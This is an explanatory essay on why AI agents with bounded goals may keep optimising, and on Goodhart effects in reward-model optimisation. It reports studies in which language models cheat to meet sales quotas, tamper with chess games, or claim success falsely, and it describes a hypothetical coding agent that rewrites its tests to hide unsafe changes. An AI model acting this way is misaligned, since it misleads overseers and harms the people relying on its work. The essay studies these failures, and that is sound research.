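After ten extra buckets, the chance of failure is about one in a million, but an eleventh still raises the score. The utility function doesn't penalise wasted water or wet floors, so the broomstick has no reason to stop.

Arbital's general reason is Cromwell's rule, under which a reasoner should never assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a claim that logic alone doesn't settle. A real computer might break this rule by accident, since with these numbers double-precision arithmetic would round $p$ to 1 after about 45 buckets, but that rounding error isn't a reliable safeguard against flooding the workshop.

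Penalising the broomstick for effort would also make it stop. If every bucket reduced its utility by 0.00001, it would stop after six extra buckets, because the seventh would add only 0.0000078. But whoever sets the penalty has to think of everything worth penalising, and a penalty on buckets would not limit how much water the broomstick added with a hosepipe.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips may not stop once it has made them. It gains nothing from an extra paperclip, but it can never rule out that it hallucinated some of the million or has false memories of making them. It may therefore keep counting, and build more equipment to count with, which can be called over-verification. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the relevant chapter, the same holds for an agent that wants only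 ten paperclips, since becoming more certain of the ten is always worth more to it than doing nothing.

People rarely keep checking that a task is done, because they have other things to do. Someone who has locked her front door might go back once to check, but she won't go back forty times when she has a train to catch. An agent with a single goal has nothing else to do, so it lacks this reason to stop checking.

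### Accepting a plan that is good enough

Arbital's remedy is to change how the broomstick chooses. Instead of looking for the plan with the highest expected utility, it accepts any plan $\pi$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \geq 0.95.$$

Filling the cauldron once gives a probability of 0.999, which passes the threshold. Adding ten more buckets would raise the probability, but the broomstick no longer ranks plans by probability once they pass, so it has no incentive to pour them. Arbital tentatively concludes that this is finally a task.

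The threshold has to be realistic. With the numbers above, a threshold of 99.9999 per cent would again lead the broomstick to add all ten extra buckets. If the cauldron leaks and no modest plan reaches 95 per cent, the broomstick has to look for a more drastic one.

The rule also leaves open which acceptable plan to choose. Flooding the whole workshop fills the cauldron with more than 95 per cent probability, so it is acceptable too. So is a plan that fills the cauldron and then destroys the world after 1 pm. A broomstick that tries easy plans first would probably never get to these, but only because of its search order. Other designs try to settle the choice deliberately. Quantilizers, for example, pick at random from the better plans.

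Arbital adds that every part of the system would need a similar limit. A broomstick with a 95 per cent rule for cauldrons might still contain a routine with the open-ended objective of saving as much computer memory as possible.

### Could a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

The 95 per cent rule makes the broomstick a satisficer. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 essay on LessWrong, that this offers little safety if the agent can rewrite its own code. His argument starts from an inequality:

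$$\mathbb{E}(U \mid \text{an agent maximising } U \text{ exists}) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}(U \mid \text{an agent satisficing } U \text{ exists}).$$

A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, while an otherwise identical satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. So if a satisficer needs a complicated strategy to reach its threshold but can easily rewrite itself, it can become a maximiser and leave the strategy to its new self. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless there are very well-designed rules against this kind of self-modification.

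The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable move for a satisficer, but not that the satisficer has to make it. Several commenters pointed out that an agent already above its threshold would have no incentive to change.

A commenter called BruceyB then found a case in which the agent does have to change. Sally is a satisficer who accepts any plan whose expected yield is at least 9 paperclips. She goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10.

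Sally knows that she would take the 9, because 9 meets her threshold. Before the toss, her expected winnings are therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 = 8.5,$$

which isn't enough. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and could expect

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 = 9.$$

So the only plan that satisfies Sally is to rewrite herself as a maximiser before the coin lands.

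The example works only if her threshold is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. With a lower threshold she is content as she is, and even a maximiser couldn't reach a higher one. This suggests that the pressure to rewrite is greatest when the threshold is close to the best result available, and that a modest threshold gives some protection against it.

Sally also has to rewrite herself only because she can't trust her later self to refuse the 9. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would decide to refuse it. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer able to commit in this way would already behave like a maximiser. A commenter objected that the two still differ, because when several strategies pass the threshold, the satisficer can use its original tie-breaking rule to choose among them.

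A satisficer that can't change its own code might still build a maximiser to do the work for it, and the maximiser could keep running after the satisficer stopped.

Armstrong also considered requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold for ever. He thought such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, since its estimate couldn't fall if it received no new information.

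### Capping the expectation or the outcome

Another reply to Armstrong is that he put the cap in the wrong place. If $x$ is the number of paperclips, his satisficer with a target of 9 in effect cares about

$$\min(\mathbb{E}[x],\, 9),$$

so it takes the average first and then ignores anything above 9. The commenter who raised this thought it more natural for a satisficer to care about

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(x,\, 9)],$$

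which ignores the surplus in each outcome before averaging.

The difference matters for long shots. A gamble with a $10^{-100}$ chance of producing $10^{101}$ paperclips has an expected yield of 10. Armstrong's satisficer accepts this gamble, even though the gamble will almost certainly produce nothing. The other agent values it at $9 \times 10^{-100}$ and would much rather have nine paperclips for certain.

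Moving the cap also removes Sally's reason to become a paperclip maximiser in the game show. If 10 paperclips count as 9, her expected score is 8.5 whether or not she holds out.

Armstrong answered a similar proposal by saying that such an agent is already a maximiser, only with a bounded utility function. He seems right, and this means the agent has the same problem as the broomstick. An agent that maximises $\mathbb{E}[\min(x, 9)]$ gets no extra utility from a tenth paperclip, but it can still raise its expected utility by making it more likely that it has nine.

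Arbital's rule combines the two ideas, since no outcome scores above 1 and any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95 will do. This rules out the absurd gamble but not Sally's problem. Suppose a coin toss decides which plans the broomstick will have. On tails, its only plan has a 92 per cent chance of success. On heads, it first finds a plan with a 95 per cent chance, and would find one with a 98 per cent chance if it kept looking. Taking the first acceptable plan gives it a 93.5 per cent chance overall, which is below the threshold, while waiting for the better plan gives it exactly 95 per cent.

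The reply therefore defeats Armstrong's argument as applied to agents that maximise a capped score, but these agents have the over-verification problem instead. It doesn't defeat the argument as applied to agents with a threshold on expected success, which was supposed to make the broomstick stop. Even so, the threshold still looks like an improvement, because Armstrong's problem arises only in special circumstances, whereas over-verification arises whenever a maximiser has nothing better to do.

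### Deadlines

The broomstick floods the workshop even with a deadline, because the deadline limits how long it can pour without removing its reason to pour.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives an example in which time pressure has a stronger effect. He examines Bostrom's claim that a wide range of goals would lead a superintelligent agent to acquire resources and improve itself. Suppose the agent, whom he calls Sia, wants only to deliver a quart of milk to you as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would be irrational because it would delay the delivery.

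One reply is that Sia would fetch the milk first and could then turn the planet into computing hardware to check that she had delivered it. A late delivery still has some value when the goal is to deliver "as soon as possible", so she could bring another carton if she discovered that the first never arrived.

This reply doesn't refute Gallow's example, which he uses only to show that some goals, in some decisions, don't justify grabbing resources. He doesn't claim that every modest goal is safe. He also separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him with his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take. Once the milk has arrived, Sia has no such reason to forgo extra certainty about it, because there is nothing else Sia wants to spend the time on.

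A fixed time frame, such as "deliver a quart of milk in the next ten minutes", mostly closes this gap. After ten minutes, the milk has either arrived or not, and checking can't change that. This works only if the objective concerns the milk itself. If Sia's score depends on how sure she is that the milk arrived, she can keep raising it after the deadline. In either case, she is in the same position as the broomstick before the deadline, so the damage depends on how much she can do in ten minutes.

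A goal needs limits on both scale and time. "As many paperclips as possible by midnight" limits only the time, and "a million paperclips, however long it takes" limits only the scale.

Repeating goals are harder to judge. Suppose an AI has to produce exactly ten million paperclips every year. It could make this year's count slightly more certain by using the whole planet to look for errors, but that might provoke human resistance or a natural disaster and disrupt next year's production. The argument for safety is that either event is more likely than a mistake surviving thousands of recounts, so the AI would avoid such extreme checking. This sounds right for an AI that people could defeat. A more powerful one might conclude that the best way to protect next year's paperclips is to make resistance impossible.

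### Current models often stop too soon

The argument so far applies to idealised agents. Today's AI agents are mostly language models that can use tools, and nobody programmed them to calculate expected utility. In early 2026, one side of an online debate about AI risk argued that the broomstick's problem hadn't appeared in practice. On this view, current models satisfice, meaning they do a job to a reasonable standard and stop, and they don't seem to reason about removing the last bit of uncertainty.

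*DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get the software behind research papers running, supports part of this claim. The five models tested failed in 181 runs. In 102 of these, the agent ended the run itself before reaching any limit on time or steps, and in 60 of those 102 it reported success. GPT-5.4-Mini ended 42 of its 47 failed runs itself, compared with 5 of 27 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

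Three of the models ran a meaningful test in every failed run that they ended themselves, but the tests checked the wrong thing, were weaker than the benchmark's or missed a requirement. These models stopped when their work seemed good enough by a proxy that they had chosen.

These figures are weak evidence about over-verification, though. An agent that got the software running and then spent another hour rechecking it wouldn't be counted as a failure. The other 79 failed runs did hit a limit, but the agents may have run out of time because they were stuck, not because they were too careful.

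Agents sometimes carry on for too long. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which describes ways to detect failures in records of agents' behaviour, covers "termination miss", where an agent continues to reason or use tools after giving its final answer. It also covers the opposite error, premature termination.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes that a separate, conventional program should decide when the agent can stop, instead of the language model. The agent submits a certificate of completion, and the program compares it with a fixed description of the task and a record of what the agent did. Because this check is finite, it also determines how much checking is enough, as long as someone has described the task correctly.

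### Reaching the end point by cheating

An agent that stops at the right number can still reach it in a way nobody wanted, much as flooding the workshop passes the 95 per cent test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests this with a sales quota. On the last day of the quarter, a language model has to record confirmed sales from its emails. The emails contain too few valid sales to reach the quota, so a model that reaches it must have cheated. They also contain tempting invalid sales, such as one that belongs to someone else or one with too large a discount.

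The quota was one of eight settings, and one of the three in which the models cheated most on average. Every frontier model in the study cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 cheated least. More reasoning made the Claude models cheat less often on the quota, but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheat more often.

Winning at chess has an even clearer end point. In a 2025 experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reasoning models told to win at chess sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe the chess test as a single toy setting, and they built a broader suite partly for that reason.

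They also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. After training, the models cheated between 32 and 170 per cent more often. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat before this training.

These results show that an end point can itself create pressure to cheat when a model can't reach it honestly. They don't show models pursuing a goal without limit, since a model that logs one false sale to reach its quota shows no sign of seeking more sales. Letting a model give up reduced the cheating substantially but not completely, which suggests that a task needs an acceptable way to fail as well as a definition of success.

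### Runaway behaviour on bounded targets

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, looked more directly for unlimited maximising. They tested two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in simple simulations where too much is as bad as too little. In one, the model had to keep a bodily variable close to a target by choosing how many potatoes to eat at each step from an unlimited supply, while random changes pushed the variable up or down. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps per simulation.

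Both models largely succeeded with one variable. With two independent variables, each with its own target, both models sometimes drove one of them far past its target, often after dozens of sensible steps. In one run, GPT-4o mini consumed ever larger amounts of the second resource:

| Step | Amount consumed | Distance above target |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 35 | 35 | 418 |
| 45 | 80 | 955 |
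| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

The target was 100. The model did not need to eat anything. It could have answered zero and waited, as both models did when they had only one variable to manage.

A third kind of simulation had no upper target but gave diminishing returns, so the best policy was to divide ten units of effort fairly evenly between two resources. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first resource from step 11 and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. Telling the models explicitly to balance the two helped, but didn't always prevent this. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an accompanying post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that models that had gone wrong usually didn't recover.

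Pihlakas and Kuriakose think these failures resemble the behaviour of runaway optimisers. One of their hypotheses is that models fall back on unlimited maximising when they are uncertain. Another is that models imitate themselves, continuing the pattern of their recent actions and losing track of the instructions.

The run in the table looks more like self-imitation. Apart from a few interruptions, the model's consumption rose by exactly five each time, as in 15, 20, 25, 30. An agent maximising consumption from an unlimited supply would have had no reason to increase its intake so slowly. The rewards also fell as the variable moved away from its target, so the model was doing badly on its official objective. However, the prompt described the rewards as depending on the action as well as the resulting state, which might have suggested that eating was worth something in itself.

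An easy way to test this would be to hide the model's earlier actions from it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the model doesn't need to see them to do the tasks, so if the escalation disappeared, self-imitation would be the likely cause.

The paper reports selected runs and no overall scores, so it is also hard to tell how common the failures were. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that averages would hide the pattern, since runs go wrong at different steps and on different variables, but a count of failed runs would avoid that problem. Much more capable models have since replaced both of the ones they tested. Still, the experiment shows that stating a bounded target and rewarding a model for staying near it may not be enough to keep its behaviour bounded.

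### Where could open-ended goals come from?

Even if current models mostly stop, participants in the 2026 debate suggested several ways that training might produce one that doesn't. Developers might train models on open-ended tasks, or use reinforcement learning that adds up rewards with no final reward for finishing and no penalty for taking longer. A model trained on an objective with no natural end, such as maximising user engagement, might learn to pursue it indefinitely.

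Training on bounded tasks could also indirectly produce a model whose open-ended goal happens to make it do well on them. Sceptics thought this very unlikely because the goal would have to extend beyond the training episode and do better than simpler habits, and penalties for wasted computation would tend to remove it.

One reply was that minds naturally extend their concerns to new situations. For example, a person who discovered that she lived in a computer simulation would start to care whether anyone switched off the computer, although nothing in her life had trained her to. This argument may apply better to people than to language models. Chess programs, which do not try to arrange further games, are a counterexample, at least among narrow systems.

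Others argued that current models stop because they lose track of long tasks and learn poorly from what happens during them, so a more capable system with the same values might keep going. This is difficult to test with today's models because their good behaviour fits both explanations. It would be more informative to track whether agents that can work for longer also spend more of that time rechecking finished work. If they do, the concern that a system will keep going after reaching its goal will look more relevant than it does now.

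The simplest way for an agent to get an open-ended goal is for people to give it one, which can happen even if nothing goes wrong in training. They may just ask a capable agent to make their company more successful, without setting a budget or a deadline.

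## How far can a proxy be optimised before results get worse?

An agent told to make a company more successful needs a number to increase, such as monthly sales. Raising sales will usually help the company at first, but eventually the easiest remaining ways to raise them may be discounts that lose money or contracts that customers regret signing.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. People now usually quote a later wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a little too strong, since a measure can stay useful for some time after people start to target it.

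Results can get worse partly because selecting hard on a proxy also selects for its errors. Suppose a language model writes many answers to a question, and a program gives each one a score equal to its true quality plus an error. The top-scoring answer is probably good, but its score probably overstates its quality, because a large positive error is one way to reach the top. The more answers there are, the larger the top answer's error tends to be.

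Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. If the true quality $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, and the score is $\hat X = X + Z$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \left(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

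If quality and error vary equally, half of an answer's lead over the average score is expected to reflect quality, so an answer that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better. Errors like this make a proxy overstate improvement, but they are fairly harmless because a higher score still means a better answer on average, so they can't make the true objective fall.

Results get worse only when the proxy's errors grow in the cases that optimisation favours. For example, a scoring program might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then keep rewarding length in answers that go on for pages. In a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that Gao and colleagues use, this is "extremal" Goodhart, while the independent error above is "regressional". The car that stopped on the ramp in the traffic simulator is also an extremal case, because mean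 speed was a good guide to commuting time as long as cars drove normally.

The taxonomy has two more types. In "causal" Goodhart, length and quality are correlated only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer makes it longer without improving it. In "adversarial" Goodhart, the system deliberately manipulates its score. Gao and colleagues thought the models they tested were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

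### Measuring the turning point

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people prefer. Developers would need a huge number of new human ratings to find out when a chatbot starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human raters by using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in their place. They treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true objective. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

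The paper uses two methods of optimisation. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To measure how far the optimisation had gone, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy, meaning the language model before optimisation. For each answer that the optimised policy gives, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, and then averages over the answers. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. If the optimised policy always gives an answer that the initial policy gave one time in a thousand, it is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the formula is

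$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Gao and colleagues defined the distance $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence. They found that the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{and} \quad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning. Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly the true reward rises at first and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation eats into the gain. Both have to be fitted separately for each method.

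The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ sampling,

$$\frac{dR_{\text{bon}}}{dd} = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta},$$

and the gain at the peak is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The whole gain is gone at $d = \alpha/\beta$, exactly twice as far out. For reinforcement learning,

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1},$$

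and the gain at the peak is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It is gone at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

The researchers chose these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted, so no theory of reward models predicts them. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

### Best-of-$n$ in numbers

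If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, where the KL divergence is 4. Solving $\log n - (n-1)/n = 4$ gives about 147 answers per question. The gain falls to zero at $d = 4$, where the divergence is 16 and $n$ is about $e^{17}$, or 24 million.

| Answers per question | KL divergence | Distance $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
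| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these numbers, ten answers give 83 per cent of the possible gain, and going from the peak at 147 answers to 1,000 loses only 5 per cent of it. A developer therefore wouldn't need to find the peak exactly.

The bottom row is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$, but nobody has checked it at $n = 24$ million.

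Best-of-$n$ sampling is also gentle, because the distance grows very slowly with the number of answers. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the last one produced. The KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so training for twice as long took the policy about twice as far. Reinforcement learning also needed more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to reach the same gold reward, so a given distance doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

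Larger proxies led to less over-optimisation, with $\beta$ falling smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's. This seems to conflict with the traffic experiments of Pan and colleagues, where larger networks found worse strategies. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and both models could write reasonable answers before optimisation began.

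The experiment's main weakness is that the gold reward is itself a score from a model. Human raters may prefer an answer that only looks correct, and the experiment can't detect this error. A chatbot trained on real ratings could become less useful while its ratings were still rising.

### Newer reward models

The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that adjust a chatbot directly from preference data without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgement of the answers in place of a gold reward, and the formula had half the error of a simple quadratic fit. Over-optimisation therefore still occurs without a separate reward model, presumably because the preference data are still a proxy for what people want.

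Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In a simplified model where the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution, they proved that the gain over the initial policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in quality, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit, and it does so very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the possible gain by about 41 per cent.

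The researchers tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on up to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward it could achieve. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, and one based on $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3 per cent. These data establish that the returns diminish steeply, but not which formula is correct. The researchers selected among sampled answers rather than training a policy, and they haven't yet repeated the test with human preferences.

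Their proof explains less about why results get worse. In the construction that comes close to the limit, each answer's proxy score equals its expected true quality given the data. Expected true reward then equals expected proxy reward, so optimising harder can stop helping but can't make results worse. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires a proxy that is overconfident about unusual answers, as learned reward models often are.

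Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make results improve and then worsen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every reward by the same constant. It scores every answer wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so selecting on it never does systematic harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that results can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then improve, depending on the conditions.

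### Tasks that a program can check

Programs that check results in mathematics and programming can be wrong or incomplete, although these fields seem safer because developers don't need a model of human taste. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could compute the true reward exactly, including for intermediate steps. They then weakened the checker in seven realistic ways and trained a model against each version.

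One weakened checker tested for "sufficiency" and could be gamed by padding. By the end of training it gave the model's work a score of 0.940, while the work's true faithfulness had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The drop is modest and was measured on only 96 test episodes. The researchers could predict which kind of failure a run would produce by auditing the checker beforehand and running a short pilot.

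Even with a perfectly sound checker, a model can overfit to its training problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language that lets a computer prove that code meets its specification. At the final checkpoint, the average reward on training problems had risen to 0.752, but the reward on unseen problems had slipped to 0.539. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite set of problems as the proxy. The overfitting here was mild, because the reward on unseen problems was still far above the untrained model's 0.022.

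### Leaving out things that people value

Reward models contain many kinds of error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies one kind in isolation, a proxy that measures some of the things people care about and ignores the rest. In its example, the designers of a content recommendation system value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Because the system has limited space and attention, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four quantities at 100.

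Suppose the system starts with little revenue but a healthy community, and no quantity can fall below zero. As it shifts resources towards the proxy, the numbers might change as follows.

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

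The proxy rises throughout, but the total peaks at 20 and ends below where it started. At first, the system loses a little diversity and gains a lot of revenue, but by the end it is gaining very little more revenue while destroying what is left of the community.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles into a final state, every quantity the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower one of them slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. They also prove that optimisation will eventually push total value for people below any given level, however low, if an omitted quantity can fall far enough and any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad.

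These conditions don't always hold. If people value two quantities equally and the system can exchange them one for one, it can keep doing so indefinitely without loss. And if an omitted quantity can't fall below a tolerable minimum, the harm stops at that minimum. For example, if a city's signals never keep a pedestrian waiting more than two minutes, an optimiser can't lengthen pedestrians' waits beyond that.

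A proxy can also fail because it includes too much. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a small reward for something that is only a means to an end can cause severe misalignment. Suppose a research agent should cure patients, but its proxy also gives it 0.1 points for each month it holds a large budget. If it spends the budget, it achieves a cure, which earns 1 point, in one month out of twenty, for an average of 0.05 points a month. It therefore scores higher by keeping the money and curing nobody. The paper's theorem covers one simple environment, so it shows that a slight error in the proxy can cause severe misalignment, but not how often it does.

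### Passing a strict test

A proxy can go wrong without omitting or adding anything. In a 2026 review, Neth argued that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered too narrow a class of proxies, since a proxy may respond to everything people value but in a simplified way. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues cite this criticism in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) and study proxies that have passed an accuracy test.

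In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People rate letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only one at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. The agent's ratings match for the first three settings, but it rates the crash at 1. It passes any test that allows disagreement on a quarter of the settings, yet it crashes the trains because it chooses the setting it rates highest.

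Twenty switches have more than a million possible settings, so an agent that misjudged only one setting would agree with people more than 99.9999 per cent of the time. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state of the world as perfect, only complete agreement rules out a catastrophic value function. Any weaker requirement would therefore allow at least one such function, but that doesn't make training likely to produce one.

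### How much must a safe objective contain?

A theorem about what usually happens needs assumptions about how proxies relate to the world. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make such assumptions in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* and work out how much information about a designer's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely optimise it.

In this setting, a designer's true reward $r^*$ assigns every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer gives the agent a proxy $\hat r$, which then stays fixed. The agent learns exactly what its environment allows and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The objective is "consequentialist", meaning it scores only outcomes, not how the agent reaches them.

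One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass, which creates a serious risk of a large blackout.

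Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

- The "contemporary value" $V_0$ is the best expected result of a policy chosen in ignorance of both the environment and the designer's wishes. A coding agent that typed at random would hardly ever get a change accepted, so the grid would go on running as it does today.
- The "primordial value" $\overline V$ is the best expected result of skilfully optimising a reward that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. A powerful agent with an arbitrary goal would probably rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants, so this value is close to zero.

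A catastrophe here means an expected result below some threshold $V^\dagger$ between these baselines. The threshold may be only slightly below the way things are now, so a catastrophe in this sense can be milder than the word suggests.

They prove that if the expected result reaches the threshold, then

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(\overline V + \overline\sigma/2)\right).$$

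The left side is how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ stands for a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, and $\overline\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the result when an agent optimises an unrelated reward. The attainability $p_{\text{att}}$ is the probability that a capable agent could bring about whichever particular outcome is easiest, if it tried.

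The KL factor roughly reflects how many bits the designer needs to specify one acceptable outcome. She needs more bits when acceptable outcomes are rarer.

The factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ appears because the outcome she picked may not be attainable, so she needs alternatives. If each outcome has a one in a thousand chance of being attainable, she would expect to go through about a thousand acceptable outcomes before finding one the agent can bring about.

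A simplified proof makes this more precise. Suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into $1/p_{\text{att}}$ groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest. The designer doesn't know which group will be attainable, so the proxy's top-ranked outcome has to be acceptable in most of the groups. Ensuring this takes some information for each group, and the bits add up because the rewards in one group give no information about those in another.

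### Is the bound large in practice?

The bound depends heavily on numbers that the theorem doesn't supply. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$ is one in a million, the KL factor is about 9 bits. If the easiest outcome is also attainable with probability one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 9 billion bits.

A person who compares two answers provides at most one bit, so this would take 9 billion comparisons, or 30,000 times as many as in the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used. But 9 billion bits is only about 1.1 gigabytes. Language models learn from far more text than that, and some of it describes what people value.

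Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. That would be prohibitive, but these figures are illustrative guesses, and nobody has measured either quantity for a real system.

### What if preferences follow patterns?

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned that a blackout in Leeds is bad would have learned nothing about a blackout in York. Real preferences have far more structure, and training on human feedback depends on it. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) builds on this structure. It examines a designer who has a family of proxies, each capturing part of what she wants, and whether an agent that does well on the proxies it has seen also does well on the others. Developers can test this by holding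 some proxies back.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of the result. It groups outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and rewards in different cells are independent. All blackouts could now share a cell, so what is learned about a blackout in Leeds also applies to one in York. The bound has the same form, but $p_{\text{att}}$ now refers to the easiest cell to reach.

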